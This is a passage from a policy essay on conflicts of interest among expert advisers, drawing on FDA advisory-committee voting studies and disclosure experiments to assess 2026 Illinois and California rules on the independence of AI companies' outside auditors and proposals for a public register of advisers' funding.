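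The recount is less reassuring than the FDA's supporters thought, because a small bias can change the outcome only when the vote is close. At a 2005 meeting not included in the study, a committee voted on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Experts who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for experts without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

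A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Its results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote from members with ties to the odds from members without ties. The last column of the table converts these ratios into percentages, assuming a question on which members without ties split evenly.

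| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio | Yes votes if members without ties split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

The first row fits the difference of about 10 percentage points for members with a tie to the maker that Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, gave at a conference years later, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who owned part of the company or gave paid talks only for that company were also more likely to vote yes. Members who took fees from both the maker and its competitors were less likely to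 vote yes than members with no ties.

An effect of this size would rarely decide a vote by itself. In the median meeting, about 13% of participants had a conflict, which is about two people on a committee of 15. If both had ties only to the maker and each was 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, they would add an average of 0.2 yes votes.

Other studies differ on whether the effect exists. ERG, a consultancy that the FDA hired to examine votes from 2001 to 2008, found no statistically significant link. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on members' votes. It found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. For speakers with a financial conflict, the odds of praising the drug were three to six times those for other speakers.

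### When the FDA excludes experts

Excluding people with conflicts doesn't necessarily make a committee stricter. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. They also found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up.

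One explanation is that the experts whom companies hire are also best able to find faults in a clinical trial. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) also warned that members with industry ties might have more expertise, and tried to estimate each member's skill separately from bias. But companies may also have submitted better drugs after the law changed, which would have raised the number of yes votes regardless of who sat on the committees.

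There is some evidence that a regulator can avoid most conflicts if it tries. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees kept the share of experts with conflicts at or below 20%, while the share on the anaesthetics committee was 51%. They didn't test whether the committees with fewer conflicts knew less.

Exclusion is still uncommon. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, covers 17 meetings of committees that review opioids. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting, or roughly 490 invitations in all. Members stood aside 15 times, one received a waiver, and seven were allowed to take part despite an appearance of bias. The FDA had still not published the criteria for these decisions more than 13 years after a law required it to.

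The FDA's rules are weakest for ties that run through a funded organisation, which are the ties most like a philanthropy's to AI advisers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the members who speak for patients and consumers. At 38% of 234 voting meetings, at least one of these members was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had taken money from the company whose drug was under review. Members often didn't mention these groups at the meeting, and even when they did, the audience couldn't find out who funded the groups. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

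### Advice about a jar of coins

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure in an experiment, which Cain describes in a dissertation of the same name.

The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and guessers. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Guessers read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed the value of the coins. The researchers always paid guessers for accuracy. They also paid some advisers for accurate guesses, but paid the others more the further the guess was above the true value, up to a limit. Some guessers whose advisers earned more from high guesses saw a bold note under the suggestion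 explaining how the adviser was paid.

The table gives averages for each group. The jars were really worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
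| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict raised their suggestions by another $4 when they knew the guesser would see the note. Guessers became more sceptical, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, and their errors were larger than without disclosure. They also earned about a fifth less, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

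Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice may inflate it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. The coin experiment couldn't separate the two motives, so the researchers examined each in later experiments (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011).

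Listeners discount too little partly because they find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students saw figures that were 50% too high or too low before estimating quantities such as the US population. Some read a warning that the figures came from someone who wanted them to guess too high or too low. The misleading figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

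A flaw in the coin experiment makes the harm to guessers less certain. The students tended to underestimate the value of the coins in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents below the real average, and the larger errors came from a wider spread of guesses. Someone who sensibly distrusted the advice could therefore end up further from the right answer.

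Cain and his colleagues addressed this with a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each guesser kept the same adviser for all four, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, while advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Disclosure therefore also increased exaggeration outside the coin-jar task and when advisers dealt with the same person repeatedly.

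These results suggest that people who hear Holden Karnofsky mention his marriage at the start of a meeting may still adjust too little for it. A confidential declaration could be worse, because an adviser who has told an ethics officer about his shares may feel that he has done his duty, while readers who don't know about the shares can't adjust for them at all. The coin experiment didn't test confidential declarations, so this is only a possibility.

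### Studies in which disclosure helped

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure is harmful, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are usually sincere, which makes their bias harder to spot. The objection is reasonable, although Cain has a professional interest in defending his own best-known finding.

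Laws that require drug companies to disclose payments to doctors provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies of them. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. They cut back on cheap generics as well as branded drugs, so they may have become more cautious in general rather than less biased towards the companies that paid them. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that made companies post payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

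Disclosure rules can at least change what people disclose. In 2002 the FDA began asking for the type and value of each committee member's conflict, and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance was soon close to 100%. But the new rules didn't ask for the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54% to 1%. The rules gave the public better information about conflicts, but the rates of recusal and of declared conflicts barely changed, so the committees didn't become noticeably more independent.

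### Company money in AI research

Research on conflicts of interest in AI has mostly counted company money, which is easier than measuring its effects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined academics at four universities. Of the AI ethics academics whose funding could be traced, 58% had received money from large technology companies. On a wider count of company ties, the figure was 97% (32 of 33), compared with 84% (125 of 148) for the academics as a whole. The figures predate ChatGPT and do not cover what the academics concluded.

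Newer studies cover more papers but leave the same question open. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It takes no position on whether the conflicts did harm. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by the largest technology companies were cited more and were more insular in the work they cited. A company-funded paper could be both highly cited and insular and still be right about the risks of a model.

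Companies can also influence research without changing anyone's opinion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the technology industry controls the data scientists need to study its products and pays for much of the research. If a company releases data on how people use its chatbot for homework but not on how they use it when depressed, academics will publish more about homework.

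One dispute comes closer to linking money with a position on policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objected that five of the 17 researchers who signed the article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* hadn't disclosed their ties to companies. The five included a vice-president of Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The critics saw it as a warning sign that people with such ties were calling for more evidence before governments pass demanding rules. Their complaint about disclosure is fair, because a policymaker who knew of the ties might have read the article differently. But it doesn't show that the ties shaped the argument, since the 12 co-authors whom the critics didn't accuse signed the same text.

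The evidence on philanthropic money is even weaker. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community. The ethnography found a close-knit network that relied on trust and reputation, had a lot of influence on policy for its size, and risked becoming a monoculture. This kind of study can show how people come to share a view but can't measure how much a grant contributed to it.

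Researchers without a stake in the question are hard to find. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, received funding from Microsoft and Open Philanthropy. The researchers also disclosed in the paper that they had received free computing credits from OpenAI, of the kind they were analysing.

### Changing minds or choosing allies

Suppose a study found that people with grants from an AI safety foundation favoured strict rules more often than other researchers. The grants might have changed their minds, or the foundation might have chosen people who already agreed with it.

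Selection alone can produce a large difference between the views of funded and unfunded researchers, even if nobody changes their mind. In a group of 100 researchers, half might favour strict rules. If a foundation that shares their view funds 16 of them and 4 of the others, 80% of the funded researchers would favour strict rules, compared with 34 of the other 80, or about 43%. A company that funded sceptics of regulation would produce the reverse pattern, and Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies do use grants to find "receptive academics".

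The drug studies have this problem too. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any company might just indicate a friendly attitude to the industry, which would explain why members with ties to competitors favoured the drug. The high figure for advisory boards in Pham-Kanter's study is also ambiguous. A seat on the board may make an expert loyal to the company, but companies also tend to invite experts who already like their drugs.

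Selection is easier to see among public speakers at FDA meetings. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reports that 82% of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023 backed approval and that 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* reports that support was especially common among patients who had taken the drug, their families, and speakers with conflicts. Lurie and colleagues had earlier counted 47 cases in which a company flew a speaker to a meeting. By paying for travel, a company may bring the committee testimony it would otherwise never hear from patients who already favor the drug.

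Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing what people wrote before and after they got a grant, or by comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. But these methods could miss some of the money's influence. A grantee who knows that a foundation prefers people who agree with it has a reason not to change his mind before his grant comes up for renewal. His views would look constant even though the money had helped keep them that way.

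Asking an adviser to stand aside or give up his funding helps only if the money changes his views. If funders merely choose people who already agree with them, the government has a one-sided panel and needs to appoint people who disagree.

### From drug votes to AI advice

The drug studies show that a financial tie can be associated with a modest difference in how experts vote, and that the direction of that difference depends on the type of tie. There are several reasons not to apply the numbers directly to AI.

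Most of the ties in the drug studies are weaker than those of the executives on American AI commissions. The FDA's voting members are mainly academics who consult for a company or own some of its shares, and the industry representative on a committee has no vote. The studies therefore can't show how Jensen Huang would vote on a rule for chips. Pham-Kanter's finding that ties to several companies cancel out doesn't apply to him, because nearly all his wealth depends on one company.

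A drug committee also answers a narrow question about a single product, so *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* could compare committees' votes with the FDA's decisions. It found that the agency followed most of the votes between 2010 and 2021. AI advisers more often write a paragraph of a report or suggest a topic for research. A study of votes would miss the influence of an adviser who keeps a subject off the agenda.

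The EU panel's votes on qualified alerts are the closest match, since an alert can concern one company's model and the members' declarations are already public. If the Commission also released each member's vote, researchers could repeat Pham-Kanter's analysis, but they would have to wait for enough votes to accumulate. Lurie and colleagues began with 221 meetings and could use only 23 to compare how members with and without conflicts voted.

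## Proposals for stricter rules

In 2026 California and Illinois adopted independence rules for AI companies' outside auditors, whose findings will reach governments. Campaigners and members of Congress have also proposed stricter rules for the government's own advisers. Readers can compare all these measures by asking who must disclose, what they must disclose, to whom, and what happens if they don't.

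### Temporary officials

Public Citizen, the campaign group that called for David Sacks to resign, also wants Congress to change the category of special government employee, to which he belonged. In April 2025 it published a report that named him among senior special government employees with likely disqualifying conflicts of interest. Jon Golinger, who wrote the report, later said the law should be "either radically reformed or eliminated entirely", according to Common Dreams.

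Golinger's statement has no legal force and leaves all four questions open. Public Citizen also claimed that the category had exempted Sacks from anti-corruption laws. This is an exaggeration, since he needed waivers from section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law.

Abolishing the category would affect many people besides Sacks, including university scientists who sit on federal committees for a few days a year. They would have to give up the post or become regular employees, who can't take private pay for their government work. An executive could still phone an official with advice without being subject to the ethics rules for officials.

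A narrower reform could cover only temporary officials with senior policy roles. They would have to publish the value of their remaining investments, the dates of their sales and the number of days they had worked, all of which were missing in Sacks's case. The Office of Government Ethics could suspend the waiver of anyone who didn't. The SEER Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced in 2025, would impose stricter conflict rules on special government employees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

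### Committees, think tanks and fellowships

The most detailed proposal for advisory committees is the Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments, a bill that the House passed in March 2019 but that never became law. It would have required agencies to publish online, for each committee, whether each member was a special government employee or a representative, a copy of any waiver with the reason for it, and any recusals the agency knew of.

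A law like this would be very useful for the president's current science council, whose members' legal status is still unclear. It would also cost little, because the agency already has the information.

Rules for think tanks have focused on government and foreign money. The House requires outside witnesses at its hearings to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, and since 2021 has also required them to say whether they help run an organisation with an interest in the subject. A RAND researcher would therefore list a federal contract but not a grant from Coefficient Giving. The Fighting Foreign Influence Act, a 2022 bill that lapsed, would have made think tanks and other tax-exempt groups report large foreign gifts. It would not have covered an American foundation that pays for a Senate fellow. David Skaggs called for full disclosure of who funds such fellows,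 which would cover the foundation, but he proposed no form or penalty.

### Auditors of AI companies

Illinois has the strictest of the new laws and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is the only state to require an independent audit of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 basic calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it is following the law's safety requirements.

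The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor's report to describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it and how the auditor manages them. The developer then publishes the report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and sends a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The government therefore gets information from an auditor that the developer chooses and pays.

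California's two laws, both signed in September 2026, are more limited. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but companies don't have to use them.

| Measure | Who discloses what | To whom | If they don't | Status in December 2026 |
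|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors list staff conflicts and how they manage them | The developer, which publishes a redacted report | A court can fine the developer up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors describe their services, qualifications and methods | A state agency, which publishes the information | The agency can remove them from the register | Law; auditors must register from 2029 |
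| California SB 813 | Designated organisations report changes in relevant funding | A state agency and the legislature | The agency can suspend or end the designation under rules it has yet to write | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| White House accord | No disclosure duty | Nobody | No penalty | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The Illinois act penalizes the developer, so an auditor that hides a conflict faces no fine under it. The auditor may still lose business or face action under other laws.

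### Ownership, fees and past jobs

Illinois forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. California's AB 1405 more broadly rules out any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also bars auditors from reviewing their own work, so an evaluator that designed a company's system for spotting dangerous requests can't later audit that system.

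All three state laws let the audited company pay the auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, while AB 1405 allows "reasonable compensation". These rules stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still be lenient in the hope of another contract.

Only California bars people from audits because of past employment. Under AB 1405, a firm can't assign someone to an audit if she worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months and had a material part in what the firm is auditing. An engineer who left OpenAI's monitoring team six months ago couldn't audit that team's work, but a salesman who left OpenAI at the same time probably could. Illinois sets no waiting period, though the audit report might have to disclose the engineer's old job as a conflict.

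An earlier version of California's AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law forbids job talks only during the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating as soon as it ends. This is a serious gap, because AI companies pay far more than most evaluators do and recruit from the same small group of people. But a 12-month ban might also have made it harder for evaluators to hire anyone who hoped to work at an AI company later.

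Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of AB 1405's. This sensibly avoids duplicate rules, but accountants' rules weren't written with safety researchers' networks in mind.

### Do the laws cover philanthropic money?

None of the three laws has a specific rule on foundation grants. Whether a grant matters depends on how officials read more general words.

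For example, an Anthropic employee might want to give $5 million to a non-profit evaluator. If she gives shares and the evaluator keeps them, it has a financial interest in Anthropic, so Anthropic can't hire it for the Illinois audit. If she sells the shares first and gives cash, the Illinois ban probably doesn't apply. But the evaluator may still hope for another gift next year, and the size of that gift may depend on Anthropic's share price. California's broader test could cover this hope, but the evaluator would be the first to judge its own independence, and the state might investigate only after a complaint.

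SB 813 comes closest to covering foundations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires designated organisations to report each year on changes in "sources of funding relevant to" their conflicts of interest or independence. A new grant from a foundation whose main donor owns AI shares could easily qualify. But because the annual report covers only changes, it might never mention a foundation that had paid for most of the organisation's work since before its designation. The state could fix this by writing criteria that require applicants to list all their funders.

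Setting those criteria will create another conflict of interest, because the state must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. People who may later work for the auditors, fund them or hire them will therefore help decide what counts as independent. The law doesn't require members of these groups to publish their interests. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Naming the sponsor is good practice, and a short addition could name the sponsor's main funders too.

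From January 2027, Illinois will require private AI developers to list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did in the past five years. Publicly traded developers, which have included Anthropic since November, will have to list only owners of at least 50%. Even the 5% threshold would exclude most of the holdings that matter for AI advice, including each Anthropic founder's stake and Dustin Moskovitz's.

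### The accord's auditor and embedded evaluators

At the White House in September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor is to assess whether a company's safety controls work. It reports to an independent committee of the company's board (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

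The accord does not define "independent". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal analysis, notes that it also has no penalties, no supervising agency and no list of auditors. A company could therefore hire a firm in which it owns shares and still claim to have kept its promise. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wrote of a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Schellman sells AI assurance services, as Desai (2026) disclosed in *Schellman CEO*. Her question is a good one even though stricter rules on who may do this work could bring the firm customers.

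On 3 December the White House and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company is to hire its external auditor by the end of the month and have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies have four weeks to choose auditors and have not agreed on a test for conflicts of interest. They could adopt the Illinois ban on financial interests now, since most of them will probably have to follow it in 2028.

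Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei made the commitment in September 2026, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed it. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, found that the companies hadn't settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

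An embedded evaluator can see much more than a visitor who tests a finished model. But she may eat lunch with the people she is assessing, help them fix problems and begin to think of their success as her own. If she helps design a safety control, California's rule on self-review would keep her from auditing it under AB 1405. Companies could reduce the other pressures by rotating evaluators and letting them publish without permission, except for details that would be dangerous to release.

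An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. It is unclear who is right, but an employee who fears dismissal may tell an evaluator less. The Illinois act protects safety staff who tell the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues about serious dangers, but its list of recipients doesn't include outside auditors.

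### A model entry for a public register

The new laws would work better with a public register showing who pays each adviser or auditor and what officials did about any conflict of interest. The table gives a model entry for a fictional adviser on loan from a non-profit to the Commerce Department. The last column shows how far existing rules already require each item.

| Field | Model entry | Existing rules |
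|---|---|---|
| Grant | Foundation F funds Non-profit N, which pays the adviser | The EU panel's form covers research support; UN human rights rapporteurs disclose outside funding |
| Amount | $180,000, covering 90% of her salary | FDA committees ask for the value of a conflict; the EU form's research table has no column for it |
| Date | March 2026 to February 2027 | The EU form covers research support from the past five years |
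| Donor's company holdings | F's main donor owns $100–500 million of shares in Company A | No specific question on the EU form; Illinois asks developers about their largest owners |
| Relationship | F's grantmaker is a close friend of an executive at Company A | The EU form covers close family; UN panel members must disclose personal conflicts to the UN |
| Recusal | She takes no part in contracts with Company A; an ethics official decided this on 10 March 2026 | FDA meeting records show some recusals; the 2019 committee bill would have required agencies to publish them |

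If Company A paid Non-profit N directly, the same fields would work, with the company's name in place of the foundation's. The friend at Company A doesn't need to be named.

An adviser may not know what the foundation's donor owns, so the foundation and the non-profit should have the duty to report it. They would send this information to the agency, which would publish it before the adviser started work. If they refused, the agency would turn down the placement. The agreement for borrowed staff must already state who pays, so the agency would mainly be adding the source of the non-profit's money and publishing the result.

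A register searchable by name would also help with Peter Kahl's concern that no institution looks at all of an expert's roles together. At the UN, it would supply much of the itemised disclosure that critics of its AI panel want. The recusal field is probably the most useful, because experiments suggest that people often adjust badly for an adviser's interests after learning about them, so it helps to know whether the adviser stayed out of the decision.

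### What stricter rules would cost

Stricter disclosure rules may lead experts to turn down the work. A professor who advises an agency for three days a year has little reason to publish her income and her friends' jobs. Excluding people with conflicts would be stricter still and could reduce expertise. The average expertise of the drug committees fell after Congress tightened the rules on conflicts. A government could limit the loss by requiring more disclosure from people with more influence. Someone who spends six months drafting a rule would complete the whole disclosure form, while a witness who speaks for an hour would name only her employer and its main funders.

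Disclosure rules can limit paperwork by covering only large donors. If an adviser works for a think tank with 200 donors, a rule that covers every gift would produce 200 entries, most of them irrelevant. A rule that covers only donors who provide at least 5% of the budget would produce at most 20. It would still miss a small grant that pays the adviser's salary, so the register should include those grants whatever their size.

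A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection to the state's auditor register, calling AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. This is a reasonable concern about competence, since a firm can be independent and know nothing about AI. It is a weaker argument against rules on ownership and past jobs, which don't depend on agreement about how to test a model.

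Privacy is a more serious problem, and in the United States it can also be a legal one. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state confidential lists of their major donors. Some supporters of the charities that sued had faced threats, and the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the lists online. The Court objected partly because the rule covered tens of thousands of charities even though the state rarely used the lists to investigate fraud. A register of people who fund government advisers would be much narrower, but a court might still reject it if it exposed small donors with no connection to the advice.

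Opponents can also use demands for disclosure to harass advisers they dislike. Politicians in both parties have written letters about the interests of people whose policies they oppose, as Ted Cruz did about RAND and Warren did about Sacks. Both had legitimate questions, but nobody was asking the same questions about advisers on their own side. A uniform register would make this selective attention less effective, since all advisers would have to disclose their interests. It would also give hostile people a list of names, which is a good reason to leave out home addresses and the identities of friends and partners.

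Complaints about auditors need similar safeguards. Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor to the state, which must keep the report while the auditor is registered and for 10 years afterward. An AI company's employees could file complaints against an auditor who had embarrassed them. The law gives auditors some protection by requiring the state to explain its reasons and let them respond before removing them from the register.

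### Remedies that don't rely on disclosure

Public funding could remove an auditor's dependence on the company it audits. Illinois already charges large developers a share of what it costs to administer the law. It could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself, so that no company could drop an auditor over a critical report. If six developers each paid $5 million, the state would have $30 million to spend on audits.

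That arrangement would give more power to politicians, who could choose lenient auditors or cut their funding. The White House has already told the federal testing centre to stop publishing assessments. Drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would limit this power, although the list might be very short at first. The federal testing centre is also short of money, with an annual budget less than a third of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Redwood Research.

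Balanced membership is a better remedy than disclosure when funders choose people who already agree with them. A balanced panel needs more than equal numbers of company executives and foundation grantees, because both groups gain from treating advanced AI as the most important subject. It should also include people who depend on neither group, such as a hospital safety engineer or a statistician who has never worked on AI. They might need a few weeks of training, but they could ask why anyone should trust a test.

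Governments could also hire more of their own experts. Congress could easily afford the amount Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows. Keeping good experts is harder, because AI companies can offer them several times a government salary. Agencies could offer higher pay for fixed terms of three or four years and require a waiting period before experts join companies they oversaw. No foundation or company would be paying these experts while they wrote the rules, though they might still think about their next jobs during their last year.
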